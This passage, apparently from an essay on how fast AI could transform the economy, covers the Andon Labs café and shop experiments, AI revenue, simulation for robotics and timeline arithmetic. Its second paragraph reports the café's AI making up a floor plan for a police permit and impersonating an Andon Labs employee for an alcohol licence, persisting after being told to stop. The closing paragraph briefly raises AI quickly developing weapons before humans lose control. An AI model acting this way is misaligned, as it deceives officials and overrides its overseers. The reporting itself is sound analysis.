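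Organisations also need time to adopt AI, and ordinary businesses contain a lot of work that is hard to check. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI on real tasks, has put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. According to Wiblin, the café's AI hired two baristas, arranged electricity and ordered food, though it sometimes missed the deadline. It also bought 120 eggs, which the café couldn't cook. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

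When the café's AI applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, it made up the floor plan. It then impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and tried again under another name after people told it to stop. Regulators may respond to behaviour like this with more checks, which would slow adoption further. We can't conclude much from the café's losses alone, because most new cafés run by people also fail and newer models might do better. The invented floor plan is more worrying, because an organisation can't hand over its paperwork to AI that makes things up.

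AI is still a small part of the economy, though it is growing very fast. In July, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to be earning a combined total of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, well under 1% of the world's output. Revenue is an imperfect guide to AI's economic effect, because customers may gain much more or much less from AI than they pay for it. Organisations had also had less than a year to adapt to agents that could build large programs. Still, AI can evidently transform programming well before it transforms the economy.

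### Can software speed up the physical world?

Software can shorten many of these physical steps. A company can train a robot's control program on thousands of simulated robots at once, then copy it to every real robot it owns. Engineers can simulate a factory layout before building it or a chip design before manufacturing it. Fast coding makes such tools cheaper to build. It could also improve existing machines, and Greenblatt's definition of industrial parity allows a short period for converting existing robots and factories.

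AI can also get physical work done by directing people instead of waiting for robots. The café's AI couldn't pour coffee, so it hired people to do it. An AI with better judgement might direct thousands of construction workers or laboratory technicians in the same way.

How much time this saves depends on how closely simulations match reality. A simulated robot hand can practise picking up a wet glass a million times, but if the simulated friction is wrong, the real hand will drop the glass. Someone then has to measure the real friction and correct the program. This is quick for a robot hand, because each trial takes seconds, but much slower for a new drug or a power station.

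At AI Futures Project, Lifland already allows for the possibility in his takeoff forecasts, and in August Halstead added a limit on the time between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. Halstead gives equal probability to limits of two, five and ten years and to no limit.

Suppose transformation requires five years of AI progress at the old pace, followed by an illustrative six years of building factories, testing products and changing organisations. Without any speed-up, transformation comes in December 2037. If AI progress is 1.9 times as fast, it comes in July 2035. If AI also halves the time for the later steps, it comes in July 2032. Halving that time saves three years, more than the 1.9-fold speed-up in AI progress saves.

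Some dangerous consequences might occur before the slowest steps are complete. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI affects the physical world from the date when people can no longer change what happens next, which could come earlier. Cotra expects that AI systems produced by a rapid feedback loop could develop new weapons very quickly. They would still have to make the weapons, but they would not need to rebuild the whole economy first.
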